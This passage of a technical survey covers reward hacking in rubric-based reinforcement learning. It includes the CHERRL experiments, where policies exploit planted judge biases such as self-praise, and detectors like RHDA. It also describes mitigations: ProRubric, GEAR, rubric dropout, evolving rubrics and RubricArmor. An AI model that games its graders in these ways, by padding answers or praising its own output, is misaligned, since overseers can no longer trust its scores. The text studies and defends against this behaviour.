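Suppose the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the first figure to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.2, because the policy has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

The answers written with the rubric are a useful target. In the medical run with the weak judge, the starting model scored 0.25 with the panel when it saw only the question and 0.75 when it also saw the rubric. The policy's scores with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so the gap did not narrow merely because the target got worse.

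Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Stopping at the gap's best value also worked with the larger policies. Across the three model sizes, it lost at most 0.13 points on a 100-point version of the panel's scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward.

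These savings are small, and a developer can recognise a peak only after training past it. A more serious limitation is that the gap can reveal a weak judge but not an incomplete rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when grading without the rubrics.

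### CHERRL: planting biases in a judge

In the Scale AI experiments, nobody knew beforehand which of the judge's errors a policy would find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this easier to study by planting the errors themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

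training reward = rubric score + α · b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so an answer with the feature and a rubric score of 0.6 received a total reward of 1.1, more than a perfect answer without the feature. The policy learns from the total reward, and the researchers also record the rubric score alone.

The rubric score still comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has its own biases. In a small check, two of the researchers graded a sample of answers, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

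The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B with four biases, one at a time, on medical questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. The biases favoured particular words (such as "empower"), warm closing phrases, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself. Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which it began:

| Planted bias | VerInstruct, onset | VerInstruct, odds ratio | HealthBench, onset | HealthBench, odds ratio |
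|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Warm closing | None | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | None | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 training steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. On both datasets, the policy began exploiting a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training first reinforces such features along with the good answers that contain them, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus.

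This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only six runs. The odds ratio also does not measure how common a feature is, and a policy cannot learn from a bonus for something it never writes. The team suspects that rarity prevented hacking in the other two runs, and rarity might also help explain the late onsets.

Once a policy had found a bias, it seemed to exploit it faster if the favoured feature was easier to produce. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, while on VerInstruct the share with the favoured format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. When the researchers directly asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking begin earlier but hardly changed how long the format took to spread.

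Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The policies that learned favoured words or warm closings kept some of the benefit of training, scoring 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

### Detecting when hacking begins

CHERRL also gives researchers a way to test hacking detectors. The team defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the planted feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Both conditions need a threshold, so the team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the onset that came up most often. For the VerInstruct format bias, the combinations gave onsets from step 301 to step 443, which shows how gradual the change can be.

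Their detector, RHDA, is a language model agent that compares answers from different stages of training. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate rubric scores or the bonus. The best version detected hacking in all six runs and placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of them. In the sixth, which involved the format bias, it was 82 steps late. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs but dated the onset less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which examined the policy's reasoning and answers one training step at a time, each missed it in three runs.

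RHDA did not always identify the right exploit. In the run with warm closing phrases, one version placed the onset 15 steps late but wrongly identified longer answers as the exploit. The test was easier than monitoring a real training run because the detector had the complete record and each run had only one planted bias. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the results do not show how often RHDA would raise false alarms in runs without it.

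## ProRubric: grouping criteria so that easy ones cannot offset critical ones

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy could meet more of its rubric's criteria while its answers got worse, which they attributed to criteria missing from the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to weighted sums, which let a policy miss the most important criterion and recover the points by meeting easier ones.

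In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "My baby has a fever." A policy trained with a weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. A policy trained with ProRubric, the paper's remedy, wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

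Under a weighted sum, the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. A small model may lack the clinical reasoning to decide whether a child needs emergency care, but it can easily add a reminder to drink fluids. If both earn the same number of points, nothing in the reward favours the first.

To look for this incentive before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9. Since a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, the deletion did not clearly lower it.

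### How ProRubric groups criteria

The ordinary reward is a weighted sum like RaR's, with negative weights for criteria that describe faults:

R_sum = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if criterion i describes the answer and 0 otherwise, and the result is kept between 0 and 1.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, which follow the stages of a task. In medical triage these are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go next. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i, either by meeting a requirement or by avoiding a fault. For dimension k,

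Dₖ = product of qᵢ over the criteria in k
Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over the criteria in k

and the reward is

R_grouped = Σ Wₖ · Dₖ / Σ Wₖ

One failed criterion makes the product zero, so the answer loses the points for the whole dimension.

Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Three concern an emergency, including telling the user to call an ambulance, and three concern care at home:

| Answer | Emergency criteria met | Home-care criteria met | Sum | Grouped |
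|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the emergency call | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| Meets only the emergency group | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

Grouping removes the first answer's lead but does not put the second one ahead, because good advice in the home care group still makes up for failing the emergency group.

Grouping also changes which improvements training rewards most. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy complies with criterion i. With only positive criteria, raising pᵢ increases the expected sum at a constant rate, wᵢ / Σw. If the criteria are independent, the rate under grouping is

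(Wₖ / ΣW) × product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the dimension

Say the policy mentions the emergency call 20% of the time and meets each of the other two emergency criteria 90% of the time. Under the sum, a 10-point rise in any of these probabilities adds 0.017 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same rise adds 0.041 for the emergency call and 0.009 for either of the others. But if the policy met each of the three criteria only 10% of the time, a 10-point rise in one of them would add just 0.0005. Grouping therefore gives the policy a strong incentive to complete a nearly finished dimension and very little incentive to start on one it mostly fails.

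Grouping cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, such as recommending a needless high-risk test. ProRubric therefore ends the description of each dimension with a failure clause, which names conditions that make the answer fail that dimension whatever else it contains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote these descriptions once for each prompt, before training. The judge gives a single verdict on each description, although the formula suggests that a program multiplies separate verdicts. In the experiment with edited answers, adding a needless test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. Removing the key advice lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points.

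Even after grouping, an answer can partly offset failing a critical dimension by passing others. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric grouped a rubric's 32 criteria into four dimensions with a total weight of 233. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, and an answer fails this dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent. Explaining the possible causes has a weight of 118. An answer that failed only the emergency dimension would still earn 75% of the reward, while one that passed only that dimension would earn 25%.

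RLR³ closes this gap by giving zero reward for failing an essential criterion, although Yu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this rule in their main experiments. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, is closer to ProRubric. When an agent breaks a strict criterion, RUBAS gives the whole dimension a penalty score, then takes a weighted average of all the dimensions' scores.

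### Appropriateness and coverage in medicine

The researchers trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical questions, using GRPO with Doubao-mini as the judge. They evaluated the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each individual conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These physician-agreed criteria check whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

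DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both measures. On the appropriateness criteria, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65), but it did noticeably worse on criteria about how complex a response should be.

The table gives the results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs:

| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
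|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

With the weighted sum, the score that resembles the training reward rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness and improved coverage, but its answers remained much less appropriate than the untrained model's. The larger model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness at 29.5 under the weighted sum and 45.8 under ProRubric.

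Repeated runs with regular checkpoints showed that appropriateness falls early in training. Within 50 steps, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 under the summed reward and to 50.3 under ProRubric. By step 300, the scores were 23.8 and 35.3. ProRubric slows and limits the decline but does not stop it, because adding material to satisfy another dimension still raises the reward.

Two judges that compared answers without seeing a rubric disagreed on whether the ProRubric policy was better than the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. Both judges preferred the untrained model to the policy trained with the sum, in 66% and 94% of such pairs respectively.

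Some of the apparent decline may come from answers that fool the training judge. Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family, measured a drop in appropriateness of only 8.2 points after training with the sum. Before training, it accepted 27.5% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, compared with about 45% afterward. The paper suggests that the key decision is often present but buried in the answer. Another possibility is that the policy learned to exploit errors the Doubao judges share.

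### Testing other explanations

The team then changed one part of the 4-billion-parameter experiment at a time:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria counting triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
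| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with one dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Word-for-word grouping is the most informative control because it neither rewrites the criteria nor adds failure clauses. It recovered 8.9 points, most of ProRubric's gain. Implicit aggregation, which gives the whole checklist a single rating, did as well as ProRubric and scored slightly higher with the larger model (47.6 against 45.8).

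Giving partial credit for each dimension also worked about as well as requiring every criterion to hold, so the all-or-nothing rule does not seem essential. In all the successful versions, the judge never scores each criterion alone for a program to add up. In medicine, developers could apparently get most of the benefit by using implicit aggregation, without generating any dimensions.

The single-dimension version had lower coverage, probably because in about two thirds of its GRPO groups every response received the same reward, which gave the policy no learning signal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that yes-or-no verdicts often cause such ties. With graded scores, however, a judge may separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on one criterion than on another, which gives equally weighted criteria unequal influence.

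The evidence for failure clauses is weaker. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the ablation removed only sentences that matched explicit expressions of failure.

Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42% shorter without restoring appropriateness. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result does not rule out length as a partial cause. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones and still scored almost 10 points higher, which is stronger evidence against length as the cause.

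Changing the weights did not help either. The team tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. In a rubric with 30 equal criteria, tripling one of them raises its share of the total only from 3% to 9%, so an answer that misses it can still earn 91% of the reward.

The paper argues that a KL penalty restores appropriateness only when it stops the policy from learning. The weighted-sum results fit this claim fairly well. At β = 0.01 appropriateness was only 27.9, and at β = 0.04 it recovered to 49.3 but most of the gain in coverage disappeared. But ProRubric with β = 0.01 scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. It kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost only six points of appropriateness relative to the untrained model. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty looks more promising than the paper's discussion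 suggests.

Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's published answers, each the highest-scoring of six samples, did better still in medicine. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about level with ProRubric's. Choosing among six answers with a rubric evidently does much less harm than optimising against a rubric for hundreds of steps. But this control changes the training method as well as the reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of the summed reward. Fine-tuning also lowered the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.

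### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare fields, the researchers used four general criteria. An answer should address the main request first, suit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repetitive material, and distinguish supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained model on this measure, which differs from the physicians' criteria used above:

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
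|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, implicit aggregation again came close to ProRubric. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while implicit aggregation and word-for-word grouping each recovered at most 3.2. Rewriting the criteria without grouping them did no better than those two methods, so the gain seems to require both grouping and rewriting.

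Science rubrics also leave less room for empty additions. They often require a derivation, which a policy cannot fake by naming a term. Of 300 edits that merely named an item, 195 left the reward unchanged. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points. It is debatable whether such answers are worse. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the sum-trained policy to the untrained model in 262 of 300 science comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model.

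The researchers cannot explain why writing improved even under the sum. They suggest that policies trained on writing may integrate new material instead of appending it. A comparison of the two placements at similar lengths found little difference in reward.

Across seven benchmarks from all four fields, ProRubric averaged 46.9 with the smaller model, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum. It did worse on ResearchQA, where a good answer has to cover a topic broadly, so giving points for each extra item is closer to what users want.

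### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Sometimes a criterion should count only if another one holds. For example, an answer that gives the wrong dose should not get full credit for citing evidence to support it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to account for such conditions false credit propagation. It can also affect penalties, such as when an answer loses points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gives no medical advice.

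Their method, GEAR, represents these relations as a graph. A language model draws the graph for each rubric before training, with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. During training, the judge gives criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, and GEAR adjusts it:

q̂ᵢ = pᵢ × product over conditions j of [q̂ⱼ + (1 − q̂ⱼ) · λⱼᵢ]

The retention factor λⱼᵢ sets how much of the score remains if condition j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for citing evidence but only 0.1 for the correct dose. If the dose is a strong prerequisite, the evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. GEAR then takes the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

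Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with an ordinary sum and with hard gating, which gives a criterion no credit when its condition fails. On benchmarks for medicine, writing and law, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. A Llama policy gave similar results. In a blind comparison, people preferred answers from the model trained with GEAR to answers from the model trained with the sum in 72.9% of pairs, excluding ties.

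Hard gating probably did worse because one mistaken verdict can remove the scores of several criteria. GEAR reduces scores less, but it can also discount deserved credit. In the automatic test, when both a criterion and its condition appeared to hold, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, compared with 19% for hard gating. On cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65%.

The graph can contain errors. People who checked 180 of its arrows accepted 91.7% of them, but this check could not find missing arrows. GEAR also reduces compensation only between criteria that the graph connects. Unless someone marks the emergency call as a condition for advice on home care, that advice still earns full credit when a response omits the call.

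### The weighted sum or the missing criteria?

Compared with the word-for-word control, which used the same criteria and training judge, grouping made answers considerably more appropriate. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete.

But the control does not rule out a problem with the criteria, and the claim in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that the medical criteria "are not to blame" is too strong. In another experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, almost as much as word-for-word grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The missing criterion and the poor aggregation rule therefore both lowered appropriateness, and fixing both worked better than fixing either alone.

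The size of the first contribution is uncertain. The new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the evaluation, so the researchers left it out of ProRubric. It also had as much weight as an average dimension, and the judge seemed to use it mainly to detect long answers. Adding rubric terms to an answer raised the failure rate on this criterion from 54% to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%.

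The effect of aggregation is not fully isolated either, because with word-for-word grouping the judge gives one verdict on several criteria. This changes how it grades as well as how the points add up. A cleaner test would collect a separate verdict on each criterion and combine them with a program, though the poor results of hard gating suggest that this might not work as well.

Lv and colleagues' experiments also support a mixed explanation. Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion, while keeping the weighted sum, raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR reached 73.3, so better wording accounted for about half of GEAR's improvement.

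Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a policy can get worse on a quality that the rubric includes. As their chat policy's total reward rose, its score on criteria for conciseness fell, because other criteria carried more weight. They grouped the criteria by the quality they measure, normalised each group's score separately, much as GDPO does, and gave the groups equal weight. This raised the average Arena-Hard score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5. The gain was smaller on HealthBench, at 1.9 points, where the training rubrics were already more balanced.

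To cover qualities that the rubric leaves out, Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on general preferences. They subtracted the part of its score that the rubric predicted and rewarded the remainder. The remainder can reflect qualities missing from the rubric, but also the reward model's own biases, including any preference for long answers that the rubric does not account for.

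## Rubrics that change during training: random omission, updating and repair

ProRubric and GEAR change how verdicts are combined, but they keep each prompt's criteria fixed throughout training. A policy that finds a shortcut to satisfying one criterion earns the points every time the prompt comes up, and often on other prompts too, because generated rubrics tend to repeat generic criteria such as good organisation. Several remedies therefore change the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* introduced the simplest in August 2026, which is to ignore some criteria at random. Others add criteria during training or repair the rubric beforehand.

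### Scoring a random subset of the criteria

At each training step, Rubric Dropout omits a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest:

R(x, y) = Σ mₖ · wₖ · sₖ(x, y) / Σ mₖ · wₖ

Here sₖ is the judge's verdict on criterion k, wₖ is its weight, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 otherwise. At least three criteria count at every step. The judge already grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

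All answers to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares their rewards. Suppose two answers both meet only the first three of six equally weighted criteria. If one were scored on criteria 1 to 3 and the other on criteria 4 to 6, their rewards would be 1 and 0. Training would then make the first answer more probable and the second less so, although neither is better. With a shared subset, both get the same reward.

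Over many steps, omission does not make an exploit less profitable on average than an honest improvement. Let δₖ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average, and let f be the share of criteria omitted. If omissions are independent, the answer's lead over the group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

mean = (1 − f) · Σ wₖ · δₖ
variance = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ² · δₖ²

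Random omission shrinks the mean lead by the same factor for every answer, but the variance is largest when the lead depends on one criterion. With f = 0.5, an answer that leads by 4 points on a single criterion has a lead of either 4 or 0, which averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria also has an average lead of 2, but with a standard deviation of 1.

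The researchers suggest, only as an intuition, that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion exploits more than it slows broad improvement. If they are right, dropout would delay exploits without removing the incentive for them, and it would slow the learning of a single vital criterion, such as the correct dose, just as much.

Omitting criteria independently works poorly when several of them reward the same thing. One medical rubric concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria cover the fact that the injury becomes rare after about age five: one rewards stating it, one rewards giving the reason and one rewards a separate section on the upper age limit. At a 50% omission rate, independent omission removes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Block Dropout keeps or omits them as a group, so it removes all three 50% of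 the time. It forms the groups once, before training, by linking criteria with similar wording.

### Late gains, and the case for early stopping

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training data: 1,000 from HealthBench's hard subset and 368 from ResearchQA. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

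Without dropout, the largest policy's reference score in medicine peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the reference scores for policies of this size:

| Criteria omitted | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
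| 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Late in training, omitting half the criteria added about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The gains came mostly from criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. In science, among criteria that require a comparison, the share that the reference judge judged to be met rose from 41.9% to 55.9%.

With half the criteria omitted, the science score still fell by 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. For 34.7% of all science criteria at step 600, the training judge still gave credit that the reference judge rejected, compared with 43.4% without dropout.

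The best scores with and without dropout barely differ, so early stopping might have achieved as much. *Rubric Dropout* does not test this, but its results allow a rough comparison. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. In medicine it would have given 31.2, about one point above. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because each is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements. A developer would also need a reference judge to grade checkpoints, or a cheaper signal such as the self-internalization gap. Dropout mainly helps developers who train for too long, which is easy to do when the training reward is still rising.

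The evidence in medicine is thin because nearly every setting had only one run, except that the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with each kind of dropout. Independently omitting half the criteria gave late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. The reported 3-point gain from dropout uses the first run, while the 2.8-point gain from switching to Block Dropout uses the second. In the other pair of runs, independent omission scored higher than Block Dropout, at 26.2 compared with 25.1.

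The science results are more convincing. Both dropout rates beat ordinary training by at least 2 points at every model size, and Block Dropout added another 1.5 to 2.2 points. But both judges graded with rubrics, so the experiment would not detect a decline in qualities the evaluation rubrics don't cover.

The researchers also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Late in training, it scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. With only one run of each, that difference is too small to show which method is better, and the test used a simplified version of POW3R.

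### Criteria drawn from comparisons

Random omission cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for missing criteria in the policy's own answers. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a human-written rubric. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from either the starting model or the policy at the previous step. o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into new weighted criteria. A second prompt merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to add to the original rubric.

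For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide might reward only the statement that limewater turns milky. Two answers that state this get the same score, even if one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the two answers can produce a new criterion that penalizes unnecessary detail.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound. Suppose that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of verdicts and that the rubric contains only some of the criteria. The error in the training gradient is then at most

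G · Σ |wᵢ|, summed over the missing criteria

where G measures how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each correct addition lowers the bound. But the bound assumes that the criteria already in the rubric belong there and have the right weights, which nobody has verified for those that o3-mini adds.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks:

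| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With a fixed general requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, pairs with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, pairs with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

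Training on the human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but correcting for length removed the whole gain. OnlineRubrics kept a gain of 2 to 3 points after the correction, so its criteria seem to have improved the answers somewhat. On the expert science questions in GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was about 38% with OnlineRubrics, compared with 36.2% with human-written rubrics. The comparison with criteria from single answers suggests that o3-mini produces more useful criteria when it compares two answers.

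The new criteria can repeat old ones. For one chemistry question, the human-written rubric gave 5 points for using glyoxal, a compound the user already had, as the starting material. o3-mini added a 4-point criterion for nearly the same thing, which almost doubled the weight on that requirement although nobody had decided it mattered more. Duplicates also let a policy earn more than one reward for the same shortcut, which is the problem Block Dropout addresses.

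### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

The rubrics for the deep research model *DR Tulu* combine permanent criteria with criteria that change during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes the permanent criteria from the results of a web search on the question. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to the question and the material the policy found, then writes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information or strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalise common faults, such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations.

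A program then removes every changing criterion on which all the answers received the same score. It keeps a fixed number of the remaining criteria, choosing those with the widest spread of scores. This limits the amount of grading and has little immediate effect on training, because a criterion that every answer meets doesn't help GRPO distinguish between them. But the program can also remove a criterion because it worked. If a criterion against copying stops the policy from copying, every answer passes and the program deletes the criterion. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 must detect it again.

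In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a policy on a single prompt, which asked for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before answering). Some answers contained Python code, a known habit of Qwen models. The evolving rubric gained criteria against irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code than under a fixed rubric. This shows that an evolving rubric can respond to an exploit or fault that nobody predicted, but one prompt is not enough to tell how often it does.

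In a larger comparison, removing the changing criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. The quality of the permanent criteria mattered about as much. Training for 500 steps with fixed rubrics raised the average on four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7 when the rubrics were informed by a search, to 55.6 when they were not, and to 54.8 when one general rubric was used for all prompts.

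Search probably helps by making criteria more specific. A model can satisfy a requirement to discuss benchmarks by mentioning them in passing, but a requirement to discuss two named benchmarks is harder to fake. More than half of the search-based criteria required specific content like this, compared with 22% of those written without a search.

A strong model is not essential for writing or applying the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, did both, the policy averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps. The average was 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

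The researchers also found that the run with the highest training reward did not necessarily score best on benchmarks. They suspect a mismatch between training and evaluation, which may include reward hacking toward the training judge's preferences. Updating the criteria does not correct a judge that misapplies them.

### Rubrics for strong answers and known exploits

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) focuses on how accurately a rubric scores the best answers. Optimisation moves a policy toward answers with high rewards, so errors in scoring those answers do the most damage. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, a scoring error changes the result only if it changes which answer ranks first. The method has a language model write each prompt's rubric from example answers that the policy being trained did not produce. These examples can show what distinguishes an excellent answer before the policy can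 write one.

A competing team's tests give some support for this approach. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with rubrics that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. Across nine sets of answer pairs, the refined rubrics identified the better answer 74.0% of the time and the prompt-only rubrics 70.1%. The team also trained three policies on each kind of rubric. The refined rubrics raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 18.2% to 22.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only from 30.2% to 31.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one and from 41.7% to 41.9% for Qwen3-4B.

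If developers already know an exploit, they can write a criterion against it. Huang and colleagues reported one such exploit in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), where policies learned to praise their own answers. As Rezaei and colleagues explain, a policy might claim that its advice is the most relevant, and the judge would often accept the claim. The same behaviour did the most harm in the CHERRL experiments. RIFL, the training method in *AdvancedIF*, adds a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failures. According to *Rubric Dropout*, the drawback is the work of writing them. In a weighted sum, a policy can also offset the penalty by scoring well on other criteria, unless the negative criterion acts as a veto, as ProRubric's failure clauses do within one dimension.

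In the OnlineRubrics experiment, adding the fixed requirement from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists to the human-written rubrics raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.0 to 30.3. On this measure, a one-sentence general safeguard written in advance did nearly as well as the thousands of model-written criteria in one version of OnlineRubrics, which scored 30.4. Rezaei and colleagues' method still did better on every benchmark, with a clearer lead on Arena-Hard.

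### RubricArmor's search for exploits before training

RubricArmor, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses language models to attack and repair each rubric before training begins. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect, which it names. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answer. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge checks whether the defect is really there and makes the answer substantially worse. A repair model then revises the rubric.

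RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the flawed answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the new criteria catch the defect without damaging the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that says Paris is the capital but places it in Asia gets full marks, so RubricArmor adds a check for that error. But a criterion about Paris's location would not catch a false founding date. An attack can expose only the defects the attacker thinks of. A broader criterion against any factual error would catch more errors, but the judge would need to know more to apply it.

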